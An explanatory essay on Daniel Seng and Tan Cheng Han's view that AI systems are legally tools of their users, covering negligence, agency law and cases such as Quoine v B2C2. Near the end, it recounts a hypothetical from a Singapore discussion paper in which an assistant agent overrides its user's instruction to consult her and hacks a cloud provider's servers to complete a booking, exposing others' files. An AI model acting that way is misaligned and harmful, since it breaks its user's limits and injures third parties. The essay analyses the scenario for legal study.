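# Daniel Seng on civil liability for harm caused by autonomous systems and AI

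## Seng's writings on AI liability and the law they apply

Daniel Seng is a law professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who writes on technology law and the law of evidence. Some of his work concerns civil liability, which determines who must pay compensation when software or a robot injures someone or causes a loss. With Tan Cheng Han, a specialist in the law of agency, Seng argues that an AI system is legally a tool of the person or company using it. If that is right, courts don't need to invent a new kind of legal person to deal with the harm. They can ask whether the people behind the system took reasonable care, much as they already do when a crane drops its load. Other writers would treat AI systems as legal agents in their own right, or make the companies behind them pay whether or not anyone was careless.

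Seng studied law at NUS and Oxford, became a partner and head of the technology practice at the Singapore firm Rajah & Tann, and took a doctorate at Stanford. The doctoral research applied machine learning to the copyright takedown notices that rights holders send to websites to have material removed, so Seng has first-hand experience of the technology. According to NUS Law's profile *SENG Kiat Boon, Daniel*, Seng served as amicus curiae, an independent adviser to the court, when Singapore's Court of Appeal heard *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, the country's leading case on mistakes in online sales. In December 2019 Seng became the founding director of the faculty's Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law (TRAIL). Seng has since stepped down and now directs the graduate programmes in intellectual property and technology law, according to TRAIL's *Year in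 Review 2025* (2025). The faculty's dean, Simester (2026), refers to Seng as an associate professor in *Letter from the Dean*.

### The writings

Seng has written little on liability, and his main piece is co-written. The earliest piece, *Book Review* (2019), is a two-page review in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* of *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* by Hannah Yee Fen Lim of Nanyang Technological University (NTU). According to NTU's *Assoc Prof Hannah Lim launches new book on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Lim's book explains how driverless cars work, dwells on their technical limits, and assesses the negligence standards that apply to them.

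Two years later, Seng and Tan (2021) gave the main statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a 23-page working paper. They start from a textbook definition of an artificial agent as anything artificial that senses its environment and acts on it, such as a web crawler or a robot. They then ask whether such a thing could be a legal agent, meaning a person whom the law allows to act for another and to change that other's legal position. They conclude that it could not, and that it does not need to be one, because the instrumentality principle (what a tool does counts as the act of the person using it) already produces sensible results. Most of the paper concerns legal status and contracts. The discussion of liability for harm runs to eight numbered paragraphs, which sketch how negligence law would work but leave many details open.

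The working paper grew into a chapter, *Agency Law and AI* (2024), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*. Seng and Tan wrote the chapter together (Wong, *Book Review*, 2024). According to the chapter's published summary, the problem of AI agency is "overstated" and the duties fall on the human developers and operators of a system.

Seng alone wrote another chapter of the same handbook, on the legal immunities that American statutes give internet intermediaries, such as platforms that host other people's material, and on how those companies use automation to qualify for them. Wong describes the proposals for limiting the immunities as modest but urgently needed. The chapter addresses a different problem from the driverless car or the faulty trading program, but it counts against reading Seng as someone who simply wants technology companies left alone.

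The rest of Seng's relevant work is on evidence, which bears on liability because an injured person has to prove a case. Seng and the English barrister Stephen Mason published *Artificial Intelligence and Evidence* (2021) in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal*. They also presented it at NUS Law's seminar *Artificial Intelligence and Electronic Evidence* (2021), where the panel included a judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court. Seng's later handbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence as evidence* (2025), covers the use in court of information that machine-learning systems produce.

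No later paper or talk by Seng on civil liability has been found. TRAIL reports that in 2025 Seng briefed a visiting German justice minister on the errors of language models and moderated a seminar by Mason on whether courts should presume that computers are reliable. TRAIL's selection of that year's publications includes nothing by Seng. It has also announced a two-day conference on AI governance and liability for the end of 2026, but the announcement does not mention Seng.

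This list excludes two Singapore documents on the same subject: a 2020 Singapore Academy of Law report on civil liability for accidents involving autonomous cars, and a 2026 government paper on AI agents. Seng worked for the Academy, a professional body, between 2001 and 2003, but both documents give the views of the bodies that issued them, and there is no good reason to attribute those views to him. Seng and Tan explicitly say that the 2020 report is mistaken on one point of proof.

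### A collision with no driver

A hypothetical accident helps explain the law that Seng and Tan rely on. A driverless taxi with nobody inside turns left at a junction in Singapore and hits a pedestrian on the crossing, breaking their leg. A taxi company owns and runs the car, and a manufacturer built it and wrote the driving software. A supervisor employed by the taxi company watches a dozen such cars from a control room and can order any of them to stop. An independent garage cleans and calibrates the sensors under a contract with the taxi company.

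The pedestrian has no contract with any of these people, so the claim must rest on tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs outside contract. The usual tort for road accidents is negligence. The pedestrian must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury that is not too remote from the breach. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not.

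Singapore's courts decide whether a duty of care exists by applying the test from *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency*, a 2007 Court of Appeal decision. Spandeck, a building contractor, complained that the agency supervising a government project had carelessly undervalued its work and so certified too little payment. The court laid down a single test for all negligence claims, whatever the kind of loss.

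Under the test, the court first asks whether the defendant should have foreseen that its carelessness might harm someone in the claimant's position, a threshold that is usually easy to meet. It then looks for proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between claimant and defendant. Proximity can be physical, arise from the circumstances that connect them, or depend on how directly one's conduct affects the other. The court also considers whether the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant and the claimant relied on that. If there is enough proximity, a duty arises unless policy considerations weigh against it. Judges work through these stages by comparing earlier cases and extending the duty in small steps. Spandeck lost its claim, largely because its contract already provided for arbitration of such disputes.

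The pedestrian should easily establish a duty of care. Anyone who puts a car on a public road can foresee injury to people crossing it, the physical closeness is clear, and courts have long held that road users owe each other care. The manufacturer can also foresee that a badly designed car will hurt people outside it. A noodle shop that loses a day's trade because the police close the junction has a much weaker claim. Its loss was foreseeable, but it is purely financial, and the shop would struggle to show a close relationship with the taxi company.

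**Breach.** A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and what it would have cost to prevent. Even if a court asks whether the taxi drove reasonably, the final question is whether a person or company took reasonable care.

Seng and Tan describe the relevant failure as a lack of care in "selecting, testing, operating and monitoring" the artificial agent. In the collision example, the pedestrian might show that the taxi company chose a car with a poor record in heavy rain, released a software update without trials, sent the car into streets it could not handle, or gave one supervisor more cars than anyone could watch. Seng and Tan argue that a court can decide what reasonable care required even if the industry has no settled technical standards yet. That seems right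 as a matter of law, since courts have always had to set standards for new activities, but it offers less reassurance to a company trying to find out in advance how much testing is enough.

Seng and Tan cite actual disputes to show that negligence law already covers such accidents. One followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car killed in Arizona in 2018. Another is a lawsuit against Tesla over the death of a pedestrian in Japan. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on whether the company had been negligent, and the paper describes the Tesla lawsuit as recently filed. These disputes show that families bring negligence claims and that a company may prefer to settle, but they don't show whether a family would win at trial.

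The pedestrian must also prove causation, which means showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. If the garage left a film of dirt on a camera, and the software would have failed to recognise the pedestrian even through a clean lens, the garage was careless but did not cause the broken leg. A witness can often settle causation in an ordinary collision, but here it may be necessary to examine the software.

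Even when the breach contributed to the harm, a defendant can argue that a later event broke the chain of causation. Wong reports that Sandy Steel, in the handbook's chapter on causation, identifies two difficulties with AI. The opacity of some systems makes the causal link hard to prove, and their apparent autonomy lets defendants argue that the system's own intervention broke the chain or made the harm unforeseeable. Treating the car as a tool weakens the second argument, since a tool's movements are hardly an independent intervention, but it doesn't make the causal link in an opaque system easier to prove.

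Under the rule of remoteness, a defendant is liable only for harm of a type that was reasonably foreseeable. In the classic authority, *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let oil escape into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges held that fouling by oil was foreseeable but fire was not, so the wharf's owner could not recover for the fire in negligence. The taxi company has to foresee only the type of injury, and broken bones are a foreseeable result of a car hitting people, even if learning systems behave as unpredictably as people often say. The pedestrian need not show that anyone could have predicted the computations that led the car to turn. The argument from unpredictability is more promising for a system whose possible harms nobody can list beforehand.

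Under these requirements, the pedestrian's negligence claim for the broken leg fails if the taxi company chose, tested and monitored the car properly and everyone else involved was careful too. Some people find this result hard to accept.

### Paying without having been careless

Under strict liability the pedestrian would have to prove that the taxi caused the injury, and the defendant would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Legislators choose who the defendant is. The United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, for instance, makes the insurer compensate people whom an insured car injures while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. James Goudkamp, who wrote about the scheme in the Cambridge handbook, finds it inconsistent with the rules for conventional vehicles and thinks it "will require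 overhauling sooner rather than later" (quoted by Wong).

Product liability falls on the manufacturer or supplier. In the European Union it is strict, so the pedestrian would have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the engineers were careless. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This test works well for a cracked brake disc, but it is harder to apply to software that drives more safely than most humans over a year and then misreads one pedestrian with an umbrella. As Wong recounts, Vibe Ulfbeck even questions, in a chapter of the handbook, whether product liability can cover AI products and stay coherent.

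Singapore has no general statute imposing strict product liability, as European law does. A buyer can hold a seller to contractual promises about quality, but an injured pedestrian who bought nothing would ordinarily have to sue the manufacturer in negligence. Seng and Tan mention product liability only in a footnote, where they leave the topic to another chapter of the handbook and take no position on whether Singapore should adopt strict liability for products.

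If the garage was careless, the pedestrian can sue it directly, but it may have little money. A company is not normally liable for the negligence of an independent contractor that it chose with care. The exception is a non-delegable duty to make sure that care is taken, which stays with the company even when it hands the work to someone else. Seng and Tan take their account of this duty from *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a 2013 decision of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court about a school pupil injured in a swimming lesson that a contractor ran. The claimant must be vulnerable and in something like the defendant's protective custody, and the defendant must have passed that custody on to another. Seng and Tan think the duty could matter where a company outsources the human checks on an automated system. It seems a poor fit for the pedestrian, since a stranger crossing the road is in nobody's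 custody, but a child on a driverless school bus would have a much better claim.

Suppose the supervisor in the control room was looking at a phone and missed the warning. The taxi company is vicariously liable, meaning that it pays for a wrong someone else committed, even if it hired, trained and managed that person impeccably. The pedestrian has to prove that the supervisor was negligent, that the supervisor was the company's employee or in a similar relationship with it, and that the wrong was sufficiently connected to that relationship. People injured by ordinary taxis and delivery vans can often recover from the driver's employer in the same way, without investigating how the employer runs its business.

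Much of that advantage disappears without a human driver. If the supervisor was attentive and the fault lay only in how the car drove, the company has no negligent employee to answer for, so the pedestrian has to show that the company itself, or the manufacturer, was careless. According to Wong, Phillip Morgan, one of the handbook's editors, calls this a "liability gap" and wants a statute that would make companies vicariously liable for their AI systems. Seng and Tan reply that vicarious liability at common law requires a person who committed the wrong, and the car is not a person. They add that extending vicarious liability to AI systems is unnecessary anyway, because the pedestrian can bring a negligence claim against the company.

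## Should an AI system be treated as its user's tool or as a legal agent?

The question of whether software could be a legal agent came up in contract law long before driverless taxis. Suppose someone tells an assistant program to keep the office printer stocked with toner, and it orders a box from an automated website. No human on either side knew about the sale. A contract requires two parties to agree, so lawyers have had to explain where the buyer's agreement came from.

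### The case for legal agency

When a purchasing manager chooses a supplier and agrees on a price, the contract binds the company even if the company doesn't know about the deal, as long as it gave the manager authority to make deals of that kind. In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White would apply similar rules to software that does the manager's job. As quoted by Seng and Tan, they argue that authority lets an agent make decisions the principal might not have made, and that a trading program already functions like a legal agent because it makes such decisions all day.

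Treating an AI system as a legal agent would bring in the settled rules of agency law. These rules cover when an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's, a subject to which Chopra and White give a chapter. They also free the principal from some deals that the agent had no authority to make, and they might make the principal vicariously liable for accidents.

One objection to treating an AI system as a legal agent is that a program is not a person. Supporters answer that an agent needs very little legal capacity. For example, a child who cannot bind herself to a contract can still bind her parent by making one on the parent's behalf. They add that the law has never limited legal personality to humans. Companies are legal persons, and so, for some purposes, are ships.

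Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, adds precedents in which the law held objects responsible. English law once made owners forfeit to the Crown any object that had caused a death, and a railway lost a locomotive this way as late as 1842. Judges also treated ships as wrongdoers, though they knew ships were not alive, and Wein thinks a modern court could do the same with computers. The computer would be an "incomplete" legal person, with duties but no rights.

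Wein also has a practical reason. A carefully programmed machine may still make a decision that would count as negligent if a human had made it. In one example, a neural network detected 97.2% of heart attacks in a study where emergency physicians detected 77.7%. A hospital would be sensible to use it, but the patients it fails may be ones a doctor would have saved, and Wein wants them to be able to sue the machine. Wein accepts that if the machine counts as an independent contractor, the hospital may escape liability, and the patient may be left with a defendant that has no money.

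Other writers make more limited proposals. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, argues that people understand software agents best by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and that these states should matter legally when users let the software choose based on the information it has. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, would treat some algorithms as "constructive agents", but only for forming contracts. The company using the algorithm would then have authorised the contract in advance or ratified it later.

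Dahiyat (2021), in *Law and software agents*, rejects the choice between "legal persons or nothing". Dahiyat would apply one standard of responsibility to simple software that acts automatically under supervision, and another to software that acts autonomously and unattended. Dahiyat objects to treating software as a tool partly because it's unfair to hold traders to messages they never expected their software to send. As Seng and Tan describe the proposed remedy, businesses would run their artificial agents through companies formed under existing law. Those companies would disclose the agents' contract terms and explain what the agents can do.

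The European Parliament went further in February 2017, when it passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider creating a specific legal status for autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. Owners would register each robot, and compulsory insurance and a fund would pay the compensation. The resolution was a recommendation and did not change the law. In 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality.

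### Seng and Tan's objections

Seng and Tan begin by calling the usual ways of classifying software agents "somewhat melodramatic", because writers who use words such as "intelligence" and "discretion" assume what they need to prove. They therefore borrow their definition of an artificial agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. What such an agent does at any moment depends on its built-in knowledge and on everything its sensors have taken in so far. A model turns that history into an action. Humans choose the measure of performance, and computer scientists call the agent rational if it does well by that measure. A thermostat could meet this definition, so when engineers call something an agent, a lawyer can't infer that it has legal authority or that it couldn't have any.

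They then argue that all AI systems at the time were Weak AI, which could not solve "an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including novel ones". Their test case is DABUS, a neural network that an Australian judge had just accepted as the inventor named in a patent application. (An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2022.) Seng and Tan found that its creator, Stephen Thaler, made more modest claims in his technical paper, where he described an arrangement of linked neural networks that might one day scale up to Strong AI.

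Seng and Tan give two examples of systems that surprised the people who built them. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after its launch in 1996 and was lost, at a cost of about $370 million. The cause looked mysterious until investigators traced it to a data overflow, a simple software bug. Twenty years later AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake. The move, known as Move 37, turned the game, and experts later called it beautiful. Seng and Tan say that in both cases the software was acting within limits that humans had set.

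The examples show that surprising behaviour doesn't prove an independent will, but they are less alike than Seng and Tan suggest. An investigator could point to the faulty Ariane code, which a person had written. AlphaGo's makers chose the goal of winning and the method of training, but move 37 came out of that training rather than from a rule someone wrote. If those choices are enough to put the move within human-set limits, it's hard to see what any trained system could do that would fall outside those limits, however capable it became.

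Seng and Tan's stronger objection is that an AI system lacks legal personality. A child can act as an agent only if she understands enough to consent to the role and to do the act. Seng and Tan also rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, under which an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. A child who shops online with a parent's permission can bind the parent, but the computer she uses is not the parent's agent, "because it is not a person".

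Seng and Tan reply that people stand behind ships and companies. Wein similarly concedes that corporations are composites with human ingredients, which machines lack. This is not entirely convincing, since people stand behind software too. Seng and Tan make a better argument at the end of the paper. They point out that a company must disclose its share capital and sometimes have its accounts audited, so anyone dealing with it can decide whether to ask for security, while no such arrangement exists for a program.

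That makes duties difficult to enforce against software. A human agent who exceeds their authority is liable to the other party for claiming to have it. A program can't promise that it has authority, or pay damages if it doesn't. If the disappointed party sues the program's owner instead, the owner becomes both principal and agent. If it sues the developer, a software company becomes the agent in thousands of deals it knows nothing about. It may also be unclear which program to sue, because one artificial agent can contain several others and work alongside more.

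Compulsory insurance of the kind the European Parliament had in mind would at least provide some money. But a human or a company would have to pay the premiums, so the robot's liability would look much like its owner's, with more administration.

### The instrumentality principle

If the program is not an agent, Seng and Tan still have to explain how the toner order binds anyone. Their answer starts with a dog, an example they take from the *Restatement*. The owner trains it to fetch beer from the neighbourhood shop and pays the shop afterwards. One day the dog fetches beer without a command, and the owner still has to pay. The dog did not buy beer on the owner's behalf, as an agent would have. The owner bought beer through the dog. (The *Restatement* based this on a case about an armed robbery, in which the court treated the robber's German shepherd as a dangerous weapon.)

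Legislation on electronic commerce also treats automated systems as tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by most American states, uses the term "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such an agent as a tool of the person who employs it. The intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. Under Article 12 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract made by an automated system cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed it. In its note, the UN secretariat warns against reading the article as giving rights or obligations to a computer. Messages count as coming from the person or company on whose behalf the system operates.

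Courts had already accepted that people can form contracts through automated systems. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In *Digilandmall*, a Singapore case on mistakes in online sales, a website automatically confirmed orders for laser printers at a mistakenly low price. The automation did not prevent contracts from forming, but the sale failed because the buyers knew about the mistake.

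The hardest case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of its directors had designed. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Orders on the exchange gradually dwindled. Six days later Quoine's software calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans and bought Ether for them at the best available price. This was B2C2's offer of about 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, which the director had coded as a fallback for an empty market. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

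B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The majority held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though nobody knew beforehand that there would be a sale or on what terms. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer knew from the writing of the code up to the trades. The programmer had not foreseen this chain of failures. The traders had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. One judge dissented on the question of mistake.

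Seng and Tan cite the decision in support of the instrumentality principle, but it supports them only in part. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that the algorithms were deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. It added that B2C2's software "does not have the capacity to develop its own responses to varying conditions". Seng and Tan don't discuss this limit in their paper. The court's reasoning on how the contract formed probably extends to a language model that shops for its user, because the user has likewise chosen to accept deals that nobody will review. Its reasoning on knowledge is a poor fit, because the engineers who trained the model wrote no rule about toner and a court would learn little by asking what they had in mind.

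Chopra and White complain that the tool view has led American courts to inconsistent results, and they cite two cases collected by Wein. In one, a court would not hold a locker company responsible as keeper of a customer's parcel, supposedly because a locker cannot consent. In the other, a court thought a bank's night deposit box could not consciously accept money. Seng and Tan argue instead that the locker case depended on who had exclusive control of the contents. In the deposit case, the court found that the bank had taken custody of the bag, but it treated the deposit of money as an offer that the bank still had to accept. On this reading, the courts disagreed about the type of transaction, and a machine could carry out any of the types.

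Dahiyat's worry about fairness also seems less serious when applied to a specific case. Suppose the assistant orders 400 boxes of toner instead of four. Under agency law the order is outside its authority, so the user can refuse the toner unless the seller reasonably believed that the assistant had authority. Under the instrumentality principle the sale stands unless the law of mistake defeats it, which in Singapore depends on whether the seller knew of the error, or should have known and took unfair advantage. Either way, the result depends largely on what the seller had reason to think. Agency law would also add a worthless claim against the assistant.

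### The argument in 2026

The claim that AI cannot handle a wide variety of novel tasks has become hard to defend. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put that length at up to 27 hours for public models on its newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, it was about an hour. These are mostly software tasks, so they are better evidence that models can complete long tasks than that they can handle varied ones.

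ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, bears more directly on novelty. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Two tests can't show that a system meets a standard as high as "arbitrarily wide", but the 2021 description is no longer a reason to put the question aside.

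Some of the supporting claims are also out of date. Seng and Tan wrote that an artificial agent would have no idea of the loyalty that agents owe unless someone explicitly programmed it in. An ordinary chatbot can now explain that duty at length, though this does not mean it would honour it.

Consciousness is a poor condition for legal status, because companies are legal persons without being conscious. Someone could still use it to defend the Weak AI label, since Seng and Tan also say that a Strong AI would really think and would appreciate the experience of others. Neither METR's tasks nor ARC's puzzles test for that.

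The drafters of the American model law wrote in their comments that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of this. Seng and Tan say in a footnote that the technology had not reached that stage, but that position is harder to defend now.

The argument depends on the premise less than the paper's emphasis suggests. The dog has wants of its own, learns, and sometimes disobeys, yet its owner still pays for the beer. If an animal with a will can be an instrument, a program can't be ruled out as one just because it is clever or unpredictable.

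Seng and Tan say that even a conscious machine could not be a legal agent unless the law recognised it as a person, and no test score changes that. This argument from legal personality still holds as a statement of current law, but a legislature can change the law. Seng and Tan's abstract says that legal agency need not hold up the law "until a Strong AI application can be demonstrated", which gives people a reason to reopen the question when they think one has been. The better reasons for leaving the law alone are that duties are hard to enforce against software and that treating AI as a tool already gives workable answers. The published summary of the 2024 version, *Agency Law and AI*, relies on practical reasons like these and doesn't mention Weak AI.

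Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to either version. At least one tribunal has since reached the same result. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the Canadian tribunal treated it as a tool, part of the airline's website.

Recent scholarship also shows that one can borrow from agency law without making software a legal agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify the problems that arise when AI systems plan and act with little supervision. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to others, and in some contexts treat that conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Their view leads to nearly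 the same practical result as Seng and Tan's, and it takes the autonomy of current systems seriously.

The tool view is harder to apply when two people control the tool. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share their revenue with the developer. The instrumentality principle can still bind the user to the purchase, but it does little to settle what the developer owes the user. Agency law has a well-developed duty of loyalty that covers human agents who secretly take commissions. Software can't meaningfully owe that duty, though a court or legislature could impose a similar one on the developer.

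Ayres and Balkin point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many areas of law impose liability only on someone who acted with a certain intention. Current AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do, and the user may have intended nothing wrong, so possibly nobody is liable. Calling the system a tool doesn't solve this problem, and calling it a legal agent would help only if courts were willing to follow Sartor and decide what a program believed and wanted. Negligence law mostly avoids the problem because courts can ask how much care the people behind the system took.

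## Should those behind an AI system pay only if they were careless?

People who want to treat software as a legal agent often want to make the company behind it vicariously liable. Seng and Tan think that's unnecessary, because the victim can sue the company for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or running the system.

Seng and Tan expect the objection that a company's carelessness is hard to prove. They reply that the claimant would have to prove fault either way, because vicarious liability also requires someone to have committed a wrong. That's true, but some faults are much easier to prove than others. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a street camera may have recorded it. To show that the taxi company tested its cars badly, the pedestrian needs the company's records and someone who can interpret them. If the law treated the car like a careless driver,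 the pedestrian could prove fault by showing that the car ran the light.

Seng and Tan suggest that reasonable care may require giving mobile robots features that stop them touching people or that warn people of their approach. Software vendors may have to pay when criminals exploit security holes that the vendors carelessly left open. Seng and Tan also cite the litigation over an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after its pilots entered the wrong coordinates. The manufacturer of the autopilot system faced claims that it had designed the system negligently, although the crew had made the obvious mistake.

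Seng and Tan apply the same reasoning to Quoine, the cryptocurrency exchange whose software bought Ether for two customers at an absurd price. They say those customers could have sued Quoine in negligence for misconfiguring its platform if it had not cancelled the trades. This is plausible, because forgetting to update a program is ordinary human carelessness. The customers' loss was purely financial, but they had a much closer relationship with Quoine than the noodle shop has with the taxi company. Their contract with the exchange might still have limited or excluded the claim, and no court had to decide.

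The non-delegable duty is broader than Seng and Tan's summary suggests. They describe it as covering a defendant's negligence in selecting or supervising the person who does the work, but a defendant who was negligent in that way would be liable anyway. The duty matters most when the defendant chose well and the contractor was careless. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank scans by urgency and pays an outside firm to have radiologists check the rankings overnight. The firm lets a second program do the checking, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage waits until morning. Because the patient is vulnerable and in the hospital's care, the hospital may have to pay even if it had every reason to trust the firm. But the duty still requires that someone was careless, so the patient gets nothing if the firm had good grounds for relying on the second program.

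### Three mistakes in an online auction

Seng and Tan test their approach on an example from Chopra and White, in which a user tells eBay's software to bid in someone else's auction up to a maximum price. Chopra and White distinguish three kinds of error. In a specification error, the software follows an instruction the user got wrong. In an induction error, it makes a contract the user did not authorise. In a malfunction, a software or hardware fault stops a correct instruction from having its intended result.

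Suppose a photographer uses software to bid at auction for a second-hand camera, and wants to spend at most $500. She might type $5,000 by mistake and win the auction at $2,000. She might type the right figure, but the software might infer from her earlier purchases that she would accept a broken camera. Or the software might fail to retain her limit and bid $900.

| Mistake | Who bears the loss if the software is a legal agent (Chopra and White) | Who bears it if each party uses its own tool (Seng and Tan) |
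|---|---|---|
| Specification: she types $5,000 | The photographer | The photographer |
| Induction: the software buys a broken camera | The photographer or the seller at first, with a claim against eBay | The photographer, or the seller if the listing was wrong |
| Malfunction: the software ignores her limit | The photographer or the seller at first, with a claim against eBay | eBay |

Chopra and White object that if the software is only a tool, the photographer bears all three losses. Seng and Tan reply that this assumes a single tool, when there are three. One conducts the auction for the seller, one bids for the photographer, and one settles the transaction for eBay. The seller and the photographer are each responsible for what they told their own tool to do. eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it develops and operates all the software. Seng and Tan think this puts the risk on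 the business that can reduce it.

Seng and Tan say that the risk of a malfunction will "clearly fall on eBay". That result is sensible, but negligence law doesn't produce it. If eBay tested its software properly and nobody could have caught the fault, eBay was not careless. Seng and Tan also cite eBay's user agreement and money-back guarantee, and a contract like that can make eBay pay even if it was not careless.

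Their treatment of induction errors has a bigger gap. Their examples are a seller who misdescribes the item and a bidder who sets the wrong maximum, which are both human slips. They don't discuss what happens when everyone gives sensible instructions and the software draws a bad inference, as it did with the broken camera. The photographer might bear that loss as the user of the tool, or eBay might bear it because the tool malfunctioned. With a trained model, there may be no faulty line of code to point to, so who pays depends on whether the bad inference is labelled a malfunction.

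### Why tools bind their users in contract but not in tort

A contract can bind someone who was not careless. A supplier who promises to deliver on Friday and fails is usually in breach, however hard they tried. Similarly, the photographer's bid binds her because she chose to deal through software and the seller was entitled to rely on what it sent. The drafters of the American model law on electronic transactions wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

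The pedestrian has no contract to rely on, so a negligence claim depends on how the defendant behaved. If a hidden flaw makes the head of a hammer fly off and hit a passer-by, the carpenter who swung it was not negligent. The instrumentality principle therefore achieves less in tort than in contract. It identifies whose conduct the court should examine, but the claimant still has to show what was wrong with that conduct. Seng and Tan write in their abstract that their approach lets lawyers "readily" resolve issues in both fields, which is too optimistic about tort.

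### How careful must the makers of a driverless car be?

Seng (2019), in a review of *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law*, shows how difficult the standard of care can be. Hannah Lim argued in the book that manufacturers should meet the standard by using more of everything, including sensors, detailed maps and training data. Seng sees a potential problem with this, because extra devices also produce extra noise, meaning unwanted variation that degrades the useful data and makes the readings harder to combine.

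Seng imagines a car with two LIDARs, sensors that measure distance with laser light. The main one and the map show an empty road, but the second detects an object far ahead that the software can't classify. The engineers must decide beforehand whether the car should drive on, slow down, stop or ask for human help. A car that brakes for every false detection endangers the traffic behind it. A court would have to ask whether the engineers had a defensible way of handling the disagreement, because counting sensors can't settle the matter.

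A minor accident in January 2026 shows that this problem arises in practice. Hamzah (2026), in *AVs on Singapore roads*, reports that a test vehicle run by the transport company ComfortDelGro detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator on board took control but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider. The operator made the last mistake but had little time to act because of how the engineers had programmed the vehicle to respond, so a claimant could reasonably want to blame both the operator and the engineers.

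Seng also complains that Lim concentrates on the manufacturer and treats the developer as incidental. The developer combines the sensors and maps with the drivetrain and safety systems, so it will often have decided what happens when two sensors give conflicting readings. Seng's negligence analysis with Tan can cover the developer, because a developer owes its own duty of care, but the claimant has to work out which company made the decision.

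### An agent that breaks in

The hardest case for the negligence approach comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It records the discussions of a working group of lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies such as OpenAI and Google. The group included Tan and Hannah Lim but not Seng.

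In the group's hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y built on another company's model. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She also gives it a link to a document, hosted by the cloud provider Z, that contains her card details. She then asks the agent to book a popular class as soon as registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. This causes more downtime and exposes other people's files, and some of those people suffer identity theft. The agent writes in its reasoning that the break-in is high-impact and that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

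It's hard to see what Alice did wrong. The group thought her conduct should be measured against that of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a user must watch an agent constantly. The browser tool worked as designed. Y and the model developer could have tested for illegal behaviour, added safeguards and disclosed the remaining risks, but the group accepted that the break-in could still have happened even if they had done all this. Z had industry-standard security. Claims by Z and the other victims might fail before a court considers whether Y was careful, because Y may not have had a close enough relationship with them to owe them a duty.

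Seng and Tan say that an artificial agent always acts within limits that people set, even when it behaves unpredictably because its designers chose the wrong measure of performance. That is a reason to look for a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person could have foreseen the harm. If anything, Seng and Tan concede that the person might not have foreseen it.

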